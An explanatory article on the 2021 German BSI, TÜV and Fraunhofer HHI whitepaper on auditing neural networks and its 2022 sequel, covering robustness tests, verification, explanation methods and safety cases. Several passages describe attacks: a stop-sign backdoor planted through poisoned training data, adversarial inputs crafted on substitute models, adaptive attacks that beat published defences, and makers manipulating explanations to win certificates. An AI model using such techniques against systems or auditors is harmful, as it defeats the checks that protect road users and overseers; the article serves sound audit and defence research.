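# "Towards Auditable AI Systems": the 2021 audit roadmap of Germany's BSI, the TÜV association and Fraunhofer HHI

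## The 2021 whitepaper and the plan it proposed

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of whether the system, and the way people built it and run it, meets stated requirements. In May 2021, three German organisations published *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio et al., 2021), a whitepaper on how far neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data, could be audited. The publishers were the Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI), the association of the TÜV inspection companies (then VdTÜV, now TÜV-Verband) and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), a research institute in Berlin. The whitepaper found no generally applicable set of criteria and tools for rigorously showing that such a system errs rarely enough, and it proposed an order of work for creating one.

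### The three publishers

The BSI, Germany's cyber security authority, began work in 1991. Later laws let it set binding IT security standards for government agencies and required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to it. In 2019 it set up a centre for AI, whose job, according to BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* page, is to coordinate the test criteria, methods and tools that auditors would need. A law in force from 28 May 2021, three weeks after the whitepaper came out, also made the BSI the country's certification authority under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, according to BSI's *National Cybersecurity Certification Authority (NCCA)*. So the BSI brought both knowledge of attacks and the authority to write official requirements.

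The TÜV companies are independent firms that inspect and certify products and plants for a fee. TÜV Saarland goes back to a steam-boiler inspection association of 1871. TÜV Rheinland, where four of the whitepaper's authors worked, now has 27,000 employees and annual revenue above €2.7 billion. According to its entry in the lobby register of the Deutscher Bundestag (2024), the companies' association supports this business and represents its members' interests to government and parliament. The companies knew how audits run in practice. They also stood to sell AI audits if these became routine, and they have since announced their first joint AI certification programme, in TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. That interest gives little reason to doubt the paper's main finding, that the tools are not ready, because this finding does not help sell audits.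 It is more relevant to the paper's recommendation that examiners get access to the inside of a maker's model.

HHI contributed research on explainable AI, which aims to trace a network's output back to the input features that produced it. HHI's head of artificial intelligence, Wojciech Samek, was one of the paper's three contacts.

### Audit, certificate, standard

Periodic car inspections illustrate the main terms. TÜV companies carry out about ten million of them a year in Germany, according to an old, undated *Members* page from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). In the audit, an inspector measures how hard the brakes grip and compares the reading with a written limit. A technical standard is a document that sets such limits and explains how to measure them, though for cars much of this is set by law. The sticker on the number plate works as a certificate because it lets a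 buyer or a police officer rely on the inspection without repeating it. Conformity assessment is the wider term for any procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets legal or technical requirements, usually before the product goes on sale.

Inspectors also use "audit" for an examination of how a company works. TÜV Saarland's *TÜV test marks and certificates* describes the main purpose of an audit as assessing organisational processes against a reference. A neural network needs both kinds of examination, because much of what can go wrong with it happens during development.

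*TÜV will auch Fahrer-Assistenzsysteme prüfen* (2019) reported that the TÜV association's president, Michael Fübi, asked in February 2019 for a safety concept covering the digital functions of modern cars, and that the inspection companies also wanted to test driver-assistance systems. Inspectors check brakes on a test bench against a set limit, but nobody had settled how to test a neural network that interprets camera images of the road, or what limit it should meet.

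### From workshop to whitepaper

The BSI and the TÜV association had been working on requirements for AI in transport since mid-2019. They and HHI held a one-day workshop, "Auditing AI-Systems: From Basics to Applications", on 6 October 2020 in Berlin and online. Twenty-two people from 14 organisations signed the resulting paper, with their names in alphabetical order. Nine came from TÜV companies or their association, five from the BSI and two from HHI. The other six worked at the universities of Cagliari and Bielefeld, ETH Zürich, Bosch, the London firm Adelard and a second Fraunhofer institute, IAIS.

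HHI presented *Towards Auditable AI Systems* on 6 May 2021, fifteen days after the European Commission proposed its AI Act. In its announcement, HHI called the paper a contribution to the EU-wide discussion about regulating AI (Fraunhofer HHI, 2021). The project cannot have begun as a response to the Commission's text, because the workshop took place more than six months before the proposal. The organisers later made the workshop yearly, and a sequel, BSI, TÜV-Verband and Fraunhofer HHI's *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), followed a year after the first paper.

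### Why only neural networks

Berghoff and colleagues sort technology into three kinds. Classical IT is ordinary software. Symbolic AI uses a model that a developer can construct directly, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. Connectionist AI covers neural networks and similar systems, in which a learning algorithm sets the internal values from data. A self-driving car may contain all three, connected to sensors and motors.

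The whitepaper covers only single connectionist modules because they have "qualitatively new vulnerabilities" and the available tools for auditing classical IT do not suffice for them. Size is a large part of the problem. A deep network often has more than 100 million adjustable values, which no person can read the way a programmer reads code. The number of possible inputs is far larger still. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a forerunner of the whitepaper by three of its BSI authors, calculates this number for a common type of image network. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour channels of 8 bits each, takes 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits, so there are 2 to the power of 1,204,224 possible pictures, and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

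An audit of the AI module alone can't show whether the whole system is safe. A car can be unsafe even if its AI module is sound, and a weak module may be tolerable if a conventional component catches its mistakes. "Towards Auditable AI Systems" acknowledges this and calls for a risk analysis of the whole system alongside any audit of the module. Where nobody can guarantee correct operation, it suggests discussing whether it is enough for an AI system to do better than people or existing technology, with risk measured as the damage from a failure multiplied by its probability. It also warns that a system for detecting skin cancer may beat the alternative on average and still do much worse for black patients.

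### Five phases, and what can go wrong in each

"Towards Auditable AI Systems" divides the life cycle of a connectionist system into planning, data, training, evaluation and operation. Developers move back and forth between these phases, testing early and retraining often, but the division gives an auditor a list of places to look.

During planning, developers specify the task, the expected inputs and the required performance. Later tests are unlikely to check for a requirement omitted at this stage, such as that a traffic-sign reader must work in snow. Developers also decide whether to start from a network that someone else has trained. If they do, they inherit any tampering by the supplier.

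The ordinary faults in the data phase are wrong labels and biased samples. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel cite data sets in which as many as 30% of labels may be wrong. Attackers can do subtler damage with a backdoor attack, which is very hard to detect afterwards. For example, an attacker might add a few pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticky note on them to the training set, labelled "speed limit 100". The trained network classifies normal stop signs correctly and passes its tests, and it fails only when a sign has a note on it.

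Training follows no standard procedure. A developer chooses the starting conditions, watches the results, adjusts the settings and starts again, relying on experience and intuition. An auditor therefore has little to compare the work against. Anyone who gets into the training environment, including one rented in the cloud, can change the data, the settings or the network.

Testing a neural network on separate data gives only rough evidence of how it will handle new inputs. Some networks score well by relying on irrelevant features. For example, one image classifier described in the whitepaper identified horses by a copyright tag on the photographs.

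Once the system is in operation, its inputs drift away from the training data as cameras age and surroundings change. Attackers can also alter inputs, for example by putting stickers on a sign. If the operator retrains the network to keep up, the earlier audit describes a network that is no longer in use. "Towards Auditable AI Systems" raises the question of when and how often to repeat the evaluation but does not answer it.

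Functional-safety standards, chiefly IEC 61508 for electrical and electronic systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, set out a life cycle for dangerous equipment. Engineers first analyse what could fail, how probable the failure is and whether that probability is acceptable. They then assign safety requirements to the parts of the system, in graded "safety integrity levels". Berghoff and colleagues place the five phases inside this larger cycle, with the neural network as one component among others. They found that, as of 2021, the IEC standard did not cover the life cycle of neural networks or their particular vulnerabilities, and that its rules for software did not fully apply to AI. Engineers can show how a piece of conventional code meets a written requirement, but a trained network has no such pieces, and properties like robustness (working correctly when inputs vary) lacked a clear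 formal definition. Fraunhofer IAIS (2020), introducing a research project led by Volkswagen, had already counted functional safety among the biggest challenges in bringing machine learning into highly automated cars.

### Six trade-offs

An auditor cannot simply demand the best of everything, because improving one property of a neural network tends to damage another. The authors give six examples:

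1. A more complex model may be harder to interpret and harder to defend.
2. A wider task needs more training and test data, complicates mathematical proof of the network's behaviour, and makes it less likely that the training data resemble what the network will meet later.
3. Stronger defences against attack often reduce performance.
4. Keeping a system's properties constant while its surroundings change takes frequent retraining and testing, which costs money.
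5. "White-box" access, meaning a view of the model's internals and of its whole life cycle, makes for better audits but conflicts with the maker's intellectual property.
6. Data and pre-trained models from outside save money and open the way to hidden backdoors.

These are tendencies, and "Towards Auditable AI Systems" gives no numbers for them, so a developer cannot use the list to work out how much a given defence will reduce accuracy. It does suggest ways to ease several of the conflicts. One is to score a defence on ordinary and hostile inputs together, so that a gain on one cannot hide a loss on the other.

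The fifth trade-off is more a dispute between parties than a technical limit, and it soon reached legislators. TÜV-Verband's *Stellungnahme zu AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023) argued that outside assessors usually need comprehensive access, for instance to source code and training data, and objected that both the Council and the European Parliament wanted to restrict it sharply. For a closed model, the whitepaper's fallback is for the auditor to build a substitute that imitates it and use the substitute to prepare strong attacks on the original. The whitepaper says this should help "at least in some cases", a modest claim that supports the view that outside testing alone gives a weaker audit.

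### Two strategies and a sequence

The plan has two strategies, which the authors want people to pursue at the same time and with high priority.

One strategy is to choose favourable boundary conditions. Developers and users should define the task together and analyse the risk of the whole system. They can then narrow the task, pick a simpler model, add organisational safeguards and, where intellectual property allows, open the model to examiners. In the extreme case, they may conclude that the application should not use AI. This strategy works with existing technology, but it gives up some capability so that the system can be checked.

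The other approach is to invest in research so that even complex systems for complex tasks eventually become safe and auditable. "Towards Auditable AI Systems" calls for better metrics, models that reject suspicious inputs, efficient ways of generating attacks for training and testing, realistic synthetic data, and tests that combine simulation with the real world. It also suggests running several different kinds of system side by side and combining their outputs by vote.

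The work then proceeds in order:

1. Researchers and industry take selected use cases where safety or security is critical, and find the best combination of available criteria and tools for each, judging them by practical benefit and feasibility.
2. They generalise the results into a modular toolbox that others can apply to new use cases.
3. On that basis they develop technical guidelines first, and standards afterwards.

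The ideal result would be a generally applicable set of criteria and tools. The plan starts with individual use cases because formal definitions and metrics for the task and its environment were missing or incomplete in most cases, so a general standard written first would have had little content. The plan depends, though, on the assumption that lessons from one use case carry over to the next.

### An illustration: reading traffic signs

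The whitepaper contains no worked example of these steps. A traffic-sign classifier can illustrate them, partly because real tests of one exist. In this example, the steps beyond those tests are hypothetical.

The first step is to set boundary conditions. A carmaker might limit the system to 43 types of German sign and let it show the speed limit to the driver without controlling the brakes. A misread sign is then much less dangerous than it would be in a driverless car. If the car acts on the sign with no second check, the risk analysis might show that the network is too risky to use.

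Three months after the whitepaper, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) published tests of the use case in *Robustness testing of AI systems*. They tested two neural networks trained on 39,209 pictures of German traffic signs. The networks correctly identified 99.0% and 97.4% of the signs in 12,630 new pictures. The researchers then altered the pictures and calculated a robustness score, which is the share of correctly classified pictures that a network still classifies correctly under every alteration of a given kind, such as every rotation within a set range.

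Both networks scored at least 93.9% for rotation, uniform changes of brightness and one common type of image noise, but very low when there were stickers on the signs. When the researchers allowed many small changes to individual pixels, the less accurate network still classified about half the pictures correctly, and the more accurate one virtually none. Scores were 94.7% when pictures were shifted and 93.0% when they were rescaled, but 85.5% when both changes were made, below the roughly 88% expected if the failures were independent. The researchers could also identify conditions in which a network was weak, such as direct sunlight, and suggested improving the training data for those conditions. They had trained both networks with very limited resources and expected carmakers' own systems to do better, so the scores demonstrate the method rather than the performance of cars on the road.

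Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues thought that the toolbox's basic tests, such as rotation and noise, would probably transfer easily to other image tasks, while tests specific to traffic signs might need adjusting. At an automated border gate, for example, the operator controls the lighting and camera position, so an examiner would choose different alterations. This partly supports the assumption that lessons carry over, but only among systems that process images.

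A technical guideline from the BSI might then state which alterations to test, over what range, and what score a classifier must reach. Once several makers and inspection companies had used it, a standards body could turn it into a standard, and TÜV inspectors would finally have an equivalent of the brake test. Someone would first have to decide whether 85.5% is good enough, which cannot be determined from the test results. The answer surely differs between a dashboard display and an automatic brake.

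### What the plan leaves out

Neither the whitepaper nor the traffic-sign study sets a pass mark. "Towards Auditable AI Systems" refers to a "sufficiently low probability of errors" and to "acceptable" boundary conditions but gives no figure for either. It calls for "substantial investments" in research without naming a sum or a funder, and it sets no dates for any step. It also assigns no tasks, although the BSI was an obvious candidate for the guidelines and the German standards bodies DIN and DKE for the standards.

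Some of these omissions are excusable. Twenty-two specialists writing up a workshop could not commit a ministry's budget or a standards committee's time, and a pass mark in 2021 would have been a guess. But the omissions make it hard to hold anyone to the plan or trace its influence. Starting with use cases and ending with standards is sensible, and other people could have chosen that order independently. A later test catalogue that resembles one of the steps is therefore weak evidence that its writers followed the plan, unless they say so or the same people worked on both.

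## What the paper found on robustness, verification and explanation

BSI, TÜV-Verband and Fraunhofer HHI based their plan to begin with single use cases on a survey of the tools auditors had in 2021. The survey covered attacks and defences, mathematical proof, methods for explaining a network's output, and structured safety arguments. They found useful techniques in each field, but none that could show that a large network is safe. That is still true, although the techniques have improved.

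### Attacks and defences

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. The attacker looks for the smallest change that pushes the input across one of the network's decision boundaries. An attacker who knows the whole network can calculate which direction of change raises its error fastest, make a small change in that direction and repeat. Keeping the network secret gives little protection, because attacks often transfer from one network to another, so attackers can develop them on a substitute network. An auditor would use a substitute in the same way to test a closed model.

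Berghoff and colleagues trace the weakness to the assumption that future inputs will resemble the training data, which fails sooner or later outside a very narrow task. The same assumption also causes the problem of drift. A network can keep learning as its surroundings change, but it has to absorb new information without losing what is still valid. In 2021, researchers had shown how to balance the two efficiently only for simple models.

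A backdoor, such as the yellow note on the stop sign, is a false correlation that the network learns the same way it learns everything else. In subtle versions every label stays plausible, so a person checking the data sees nothing wrong. Defenders therefore look for pictures that the trained network processes differently inside from others of the same class. This worked only some of the time in 2021, and "Towards Auditable AI Systems" doubts that a fully automatic method will ever be perfect, since it may take human knowledge to tell a planted pattern from a harmless one. It also recommends ordinary precautions, such as vetting developers and restricting access to the training machines.

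Adversarial training was one of the most promising defences against altered inputs. Developers generate attacks during training and teach the network the right answers to them. This protects against the kinds of attack the network has seen, but strong attacks take a lot of computing time to generate, and training on weak ones leaves the network vulnerable to strong ones. Adversarial training also doesn't prove that a network is secure, because a better attack may still exist even if an examiner has tried a thousand without success. Researchers have often found one by designing it around the particular defence. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), such "adaptive" attacks got past more than 50 defences published at leading venues.

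The whitepaper suggests scoring a defence on ordinary as well as hostile inputs. If only hostile inputs counted, a network that rejected everything would score perfectly but be useless. Scoring only on ordinary inputs would also mislead, since in the traffic-sign tests the more accurate network was the one that small pixel changes defeated.

A network's score on hostile inputs depends on the quality of the attack used to test it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks. Their co-author Battista Biggio also worked on the 2021 whitepaper. They scored each attack against the best combined result of all the attacks on the same network, with 100% meaning that it matched that result. One well-known attack, APGD, reached 90.9% when run from one software library and 26% when run from another, because of details such as the number of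 restarts. An inspector who used the second library would report a weak network as robust, so a test standard would have to specify the software as well as the attack.

The whitepaper's pessimism about robustness has held up. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider even the simplest version of the problem, robustness to small changes in the input, largely unsolved.

### Proving how a network behaves

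Testing can miss failures, so verification tries to prove that none exist in a defined set of inputs. Since nobody can try every input, the main technique, abstract interpretation, represents the whole set as a geometric shape, calculates how each layer of the network changes it, and checks the final shape for failures.

A tiny network shows how this works. It has two inputs, sensor readings x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.5, and each may be off by 0.1. So x1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6]. The network calculates:

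- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − h2 + 0.3

ReLU, a standard building block, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a positive y means "brake", and the auditor wants proof that y stays positive for every permitted pair of readings.

The method that needs the least computation calculates the range of each quantity separately. The value of x1 − x2 is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The range of x1 + x2 − 1 is also [0.3, 0.7]. So y lies between 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1 and 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7. The proof fails because this range includes negative numbers.

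But y can't reach −0.1, because that would require both h1 = 0.3, which needs x1 = 0.9, and h2 = 0.7, which needs x1 = 1.1. A more careful method takes into account that h1 and h2 depend on the same x1. Neither sum is ever negative here, so ReLU changes nothing, and y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.3 = 1.3 − 2·x2. That lies in [0.1, 0.5], so y is always positive and the proof succeeds.

The second method carries formulas through the network instead of pairs of numbers, which gets harder when a ReLU can switch between off and on. If its input z can be anything from −0.2 to 0.6, its output follows a bent line. The software can cover the bend with a straight upper bound, 0.75·z + 0.15. This is quick, but it allows an output of 0.15 at z = 0, where the true output is 0, and such errors add up over many layers. The software can instead split the problem into a negative and a positive case and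 solve each exactly. This is more precise but takes more computing, because 20 such units may produce over a million cases.

Berghoff and colleagues list four shortcomings of the technique as of 2021:

1. Most proofs covered small independent changes to each input value. Work on rotation and other geometric changes had only just begun, and changes with a real-world meaning still lay ahead.
2. The approximations needed a better balance between precision and cost.
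3. Researchers had mostly treated simple classifiers, and other network types and tasks remained.
4. Full guarantees were possible only for small and medium networks, well short of those in practical use. The authors considered this the biggest problem.

An annual competition measures progress in software for verifying neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported 13 programs and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, proving the stated property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers produced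 in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second.

The success rate of 94% overstates what an auditor could do with a commercial system, because researchers propose problems that the software has some chance of solving. One network in the competition has 138 million adjustable values, but only 18 problems concern it, and some of those alter a single pixel. The proposers of two vision transformers (a newer type of image network) cut them down to at most 76,000 values and two or three layers to make them verifiable, and the reduced networks classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. Some proofs now cover camera movement, a change with real-world meaning, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Researchers have made progress on all four shortcomings, but scale is still the main one.

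The whitepaper also recommended certifiable training, in which developers train a network so that proofs about it become easier. The competition report has figures that indicate how much accuracy this sacrifices. One such network classifies 83.5% of small test pictures correctly, and the software could prove that 66.0% stay correct when every colour value shifts by up to 2/255. A network trained for shifts of up to 8/255 classifies 57.2% correctly, with 35.5% proven to stay correct. Time limits make the networks harder to compare. A wider version of the first network classifies more pictures correctly (85.4%), but the software could prove fewer robust (60.3%). It ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's pictures, against 6.6% for the narrower one. If most of those pictures are in fact robust, the wider network may be better on both counts.

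Most of these proofs concern pointwise robustness. They take one input and show that the network gives the same answer for every input in its neighbourhood, so even a perfect verifier would leave other inputs unchecked. For example, one set of competition problems uses three networks that read German traffic signs, with three randomly chosen pictures for each network. Proofs about those nine pictures would not cover other pictures, such as a future one of a sign in fog. Establishing that the system is robust would require proving the property for all future inputs, which Berghoff and colleagues consider infeasible for most applications.

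The exceptions are systems with few inputs. The 2026 competition includes safety certificates for controllers whose state consists of two to six numbers and whose networks have no more than about 4,000 values. For these controllers, the software has to prove the property over the entire permitted range, so the result covers every situation in the specification. This supports the whitepaper's advice to narrow the task where possible.

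An auditor also has to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed verifier that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such result from the winner. They want verifiers to eventually supply a proof that other software can check. For now, a certificate should at least name the verifier and its version.

### Explaining a network's output

If nobody can prove what a network will do, an auditor might at least ask why it gave a particular answer. BSI, TÜV-Verband and Fraunhofer HHI compare three ways to find out, which differ in how they treat the network. The tiny network above, which outputs 0.3 for readings of 1.0 and 0.5, can illustrate them.

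Perturbation methods change the inputs and measure how the output changes. Here, raising x2 by 0.1 lowers y by 0.2, and changing x1 slightly has no effect. Surrogate methods such as LIME run the network on many nearby inputs and fit a simpler model to the outputs, in this case the line y = 1.3 − 2·x2.

Structure-based methods work backwards through the network. The best known, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the output among the units that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. Here h1 contributed +0.5, h2 contributed −0.5 and the constant contributed +0.3. One layer further back, x1 receives +1.0 through h1 and −1.0 through h2, for a total of 0. The other input, x2, receives −0.5 through each, for a total of −1.0. The constants account for the remaining 1.3, and the shares add up to the output (0 − 1.0 + 1.3 = 0.3).

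All three methods find that x1 doesn't matter, because the network is a straight line within this range. In large networks they often disagree. Perturbation takes many runs, and its results depend on how one alters the input, because a picture with a grey square in the middle may not resemble anything the network was trained on. The results of surrogates depend on which points one samples. LRP needs access to the network's internals, but it is fast, and the whitepaper rates its explanations higher on a range of criteria. Wojciech Samek, one of the whitepaper's contacts, helped to invent LRP, so this rating needs independent support.

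In LRP's best-known success, the relevance scores lay on a copyright tag, which revealed that the network was using the tag to recognise horses. Researchers call such a system a Clever Hans, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Another network detected pneumonia partly from the word "portable" on X-ray images. The problem persists. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a network that was supposed to judge whether a face was smiling but had learned to use a watermark.

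In cases like these, the explanation only has to raise a suspicion, which a developer can test by removing the tag and seeing whether the network still finds the horse. But an auditor who wants to use a clean-looking explanation as evidence that a network is sound needs assurance that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network does.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested the faithfulness of several methods, including SHAP, which divides credit for an output among the inputs. For 116 features inside a language model, the scores correlated only weakly (0.26 to 0.28) with how much the output changed when the researchers altered the feature, and they barely predicted the direction of the change.

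Researchers don't agree on how to test explanations either. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, some tests remove the most important inputs, while others check whether the scores add up to the output, which some methods pass by construction. The version of LRP in the example above would pass the second test on any network. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares LRP with other methods on networks trained on cell data by masking genes according to their relevance scores, a removal approach that Samek and colleagues had described in 2017. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Samek's group disputed another popular test, which scrambles a network's values and checks whether the explanation changes.

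The whitepaper did not discuss deliberate manipulation of explanations, which may be the bigger problem for an audit. A maker who wants a certificate has a reason to produce reassuring explanations. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) surveys ways to do this, including altering inputs, poisoning training data and changing the model itself. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations added after the fact are of "very limited use" when the parties' interests conflict, though much of this criticism would not apply to models simple enough to read directly. Inspectors also know about the problem. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, covers the security of explanation methods, and two of its contributors work at the TÜV company TÜViT.

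In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), the BSI accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models, but calls their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures questionable. It wrote the paper partly for experts on the committees working out how to apply the AI Act. The industry association Silicon Saxony, in its summary *BSI* (2025), names disagreement between methods and susceptibility to manipulation as the main issues.

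Samek remains more optimistic. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Interview Wojciech Samek*, he retells the horse story and calls explainability decisive for catching errors early. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Nachvollziehbare KI* (2025), a whitepaper he co-wrote, discusses what different groups need from an explanation. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Samek's examples mostly concern people looking for faults in their own systems, while the BSI is worried about inspectors who have to rely on explanations from someone else. The favourable rating of LRP in 2021 is defensible for development work, but it does not make LRP output good evidence for a certificate.

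### Arguing for safety without a proof

Berghoff and colleagues recommend Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) for cases where existing standards do not fit. Safety engineers in other industries use this method to approve systems that they cannot fully prove safe. The maker states a claim about the system, supplies evidence such as test results, proofs or records of the development process, and writes out the argument that connects them. An assessor can then challenge each step separately. Adelard, the London firm where co-author Heidy Khlaaf worked at the time of the workshop, developed CAE, so this recommendation also came partly from people with a stake in the method.

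For the dashboard sign reader, the top claim might be that it rarely misleads the driver. One supporting claim would be that it reads ordinary signs correctly, with the 99.0% test score as evidence. Another would be that it works despite rotation and changing light. A third would be that a wrong display does limited harm because the car does not act on it.

People who build such a case tend to look for evidence that supports it. The whitepaper therefore suggests adding counterclaims, so that assessors repeatedly ask why the system might not be safe. One counterclaim would be that stickers make the sign reader fail, which the test results confirm. The maker would then have to fix the network, or narrow the claim to signs without stickers and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Another might be that the robustness score came from a badly implemented attack, which the assessor could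 check by running a second library's version of the attack.

CAE can combine proofs about small components with tests of large ones, and it shows the gaps between them. But it does not strengthen weak evidence, and the whitepaper gives no rule for when an argument is good enough, so two competent assessors could read the same case and reach opposite decisions.

### Large language models

The whitepaper did not consider large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Its verdict on attacks also applies to them, and the problem is worse. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong label. Rando and colleagues point out that there is no formal definition of a harmful chatbot answer and no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Automatic search works poorly on text, so people still find the strongest attacks by hand, and an examiner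 cannot rely on a program to find the worst case. Chatbots also need two scores, because a model can look perfectly safe by refusing every request.

Verifying today's language models is even harder than verifying the networks of 2021. A small language model has around a billion adjustable values, and it is unclear what property one would prove. The competition's sentence problems show what is possible today. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the software verifies only a small classifier of about 4,000 values that sorts these lists into two classes. The classifier could filter input to a chatbot, but the proof would not cover the chatbot.

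Explanation methods have been easier to extend to language models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces software that lets LRP handle every operation in one version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Being able to run LRP on a language model doesn't make its explanations faithful, and the weak correlations for SHAP and similar methods came from a language model.

CAE carries over best because its form does not depend on the type of system, but finding evidence for it is difficult. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that the AI models often used as judges instead perform worse than people and may themselves be vulnerable to attack. Companies also update their hosted models without notice, so the test results in a safety case may describe a version no longer running.

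## The 2022 sequel and later German audit schemes

The BSI, the TÜV association and HHI held their second workshop on 26 October 2021 in Berlin. The resulting paper, subtitled "From Principles to Practice", came out in May 2022. Of its 21 authors, seven worked for TÜV companies, their association or their AI lab, three for the BSI and three for HHI. The other eight included two researchers from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The three organizations expected auditors to need methods and tools for the AI Act's technical requirements within two to three years. They found that most were still missing and proposed a way to measure the gap.

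### The Certification Readiness Matrix

The Certification Readiness Matrix is a table of scores for how well auditors can check an AI system, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (fully). Its rows are the phases of the system's life, plus its embedding in an organisation, a use case and the physical world. Its columns are seven technical aspects:

- **Security:** resistance to attacks, such as altered inputs and poisoned training data.
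- **Safety:** protection of people, organisations and property from harm.
- **Performance:** how well the system does its task, by the relevant metrics.
- **Robustness:** coping with natural variation in the inputs, including situations absent from the training data.
- **Interpretability and explainability:** how well people can understand the system's decisions.
- **Traceability:** records of design decisions, data, training and operation.
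- **Risk management:** identifying, ranking and reducing risks.

The authors left out bias, data privacy and human oversight because they wanted aspects that an examiner can assess objectively. A high score means that good ways of checking a property exist, not that any system has the property. A dangerous system could therefore score 10 for safety if auditors could reliably show that it was dangerous.

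The authors relied on experience and intuition to assign the scores, which they warned readers not to overrate. They scored the applications presented in the workshop's ten talks, then gave each cell of the published matrix the highest score from any talk. They withheld the scores for individual talks to avoid misunderstandings. They designed the matrix after the workshop, so the speakers had not set out to cover its cells, and no talk covered all seven aspects.

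Taking the maximum shows what is possible in the best case, which can be far from the usual one. The following scores are invented. They show four of the aspects in one phase for three imaginary applications:

| | Security | Robustness | Interpretability | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application A | 2 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Application B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Application C | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
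| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Each of the three applications has at least two scores of 2 or less, so auditors could not check all four aspects fairly well for any of them. A matrix built from the maximum row would make it look as though they could.

One of the real talks, for example, presented a lane-keeping system whose steering network has only 19 artificial neurons, and researchers could work out what each of them did. According to the talk, this is impossible for larger networks. If the top score for interpretability came from this system, an auditor could learn little from the score about an ordinary car. Even in this system, a conventional image network processed the camera pictures before they reached the 19 neurons.

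Using the maximum also makes the matrix less reliable for its main purpose, which was to track progress. Adding a talk can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a workshop with more talks would tend to produce higher scores even if auditing had not improved.

Traceability and risk management came out highest, along with parts of performance, because auditors can largely adapt methods they already use for ordinary software. For instance, they can check whether a developer recorded every training run without knowing whether the resulting network is any good. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work, and the 2022 paper described breakthroughs allowing full auditability as unlikely in the near future. These pessimistic findings are more credible than the optimistic ones, because using a maximum makes auditability look better than it usually is. They still rest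 on intuition, but they agree with the 2021 paper's review of individual tools.

### A skin-cancer app and a gap in biometric tests

One talk described a mobile app for detecting skin cancer, linked to a telemedicine platform. The assessors used TÜV Austria's Trusted AI catalogue, which covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and privacy. Its questions depend on an application's risk. The assessors found problems with personal data and bias, but concluded that the developers had consistently built ethical principles into the design. The talk's summary gives no error rates.

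Both problems lie outside the matrix, so even a perfect set of scores for this app would not have revealed them. At the time, the catalogue covered only low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. The 2022 paper lists health among the AI Act's high-risk areas, but the summary does not explain how an app that might overlook a melanoma qualified as low-risk.

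Winter, Eder and colleagues presented TÜV Austria's catalogue in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* on 17 March 2021, seven weeks before the first German whitepaper, and it was therefore not based on the German work. Two of them, Thomas Doms and Johannes Weissenböck, then co-wrote the 2022 paper, so the documented influence is that of TÜV Austria on the workshop. According to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), the Austrians regard machine-learning systems as white boxes that people can analyse in detail, whereas the BSI usually stresses their black-box properties. Both descriptions are defensible, because an examiner with access can read every value in a network and still not know what the network will do.

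Doms also co-wrote *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), which describes the catalogue. The catalogue centres on "functional trustworthiness", which requires the maker to define statistically where the system will be used, set minimum performance levels according to the risk, and test the system on independent samples from that setting.

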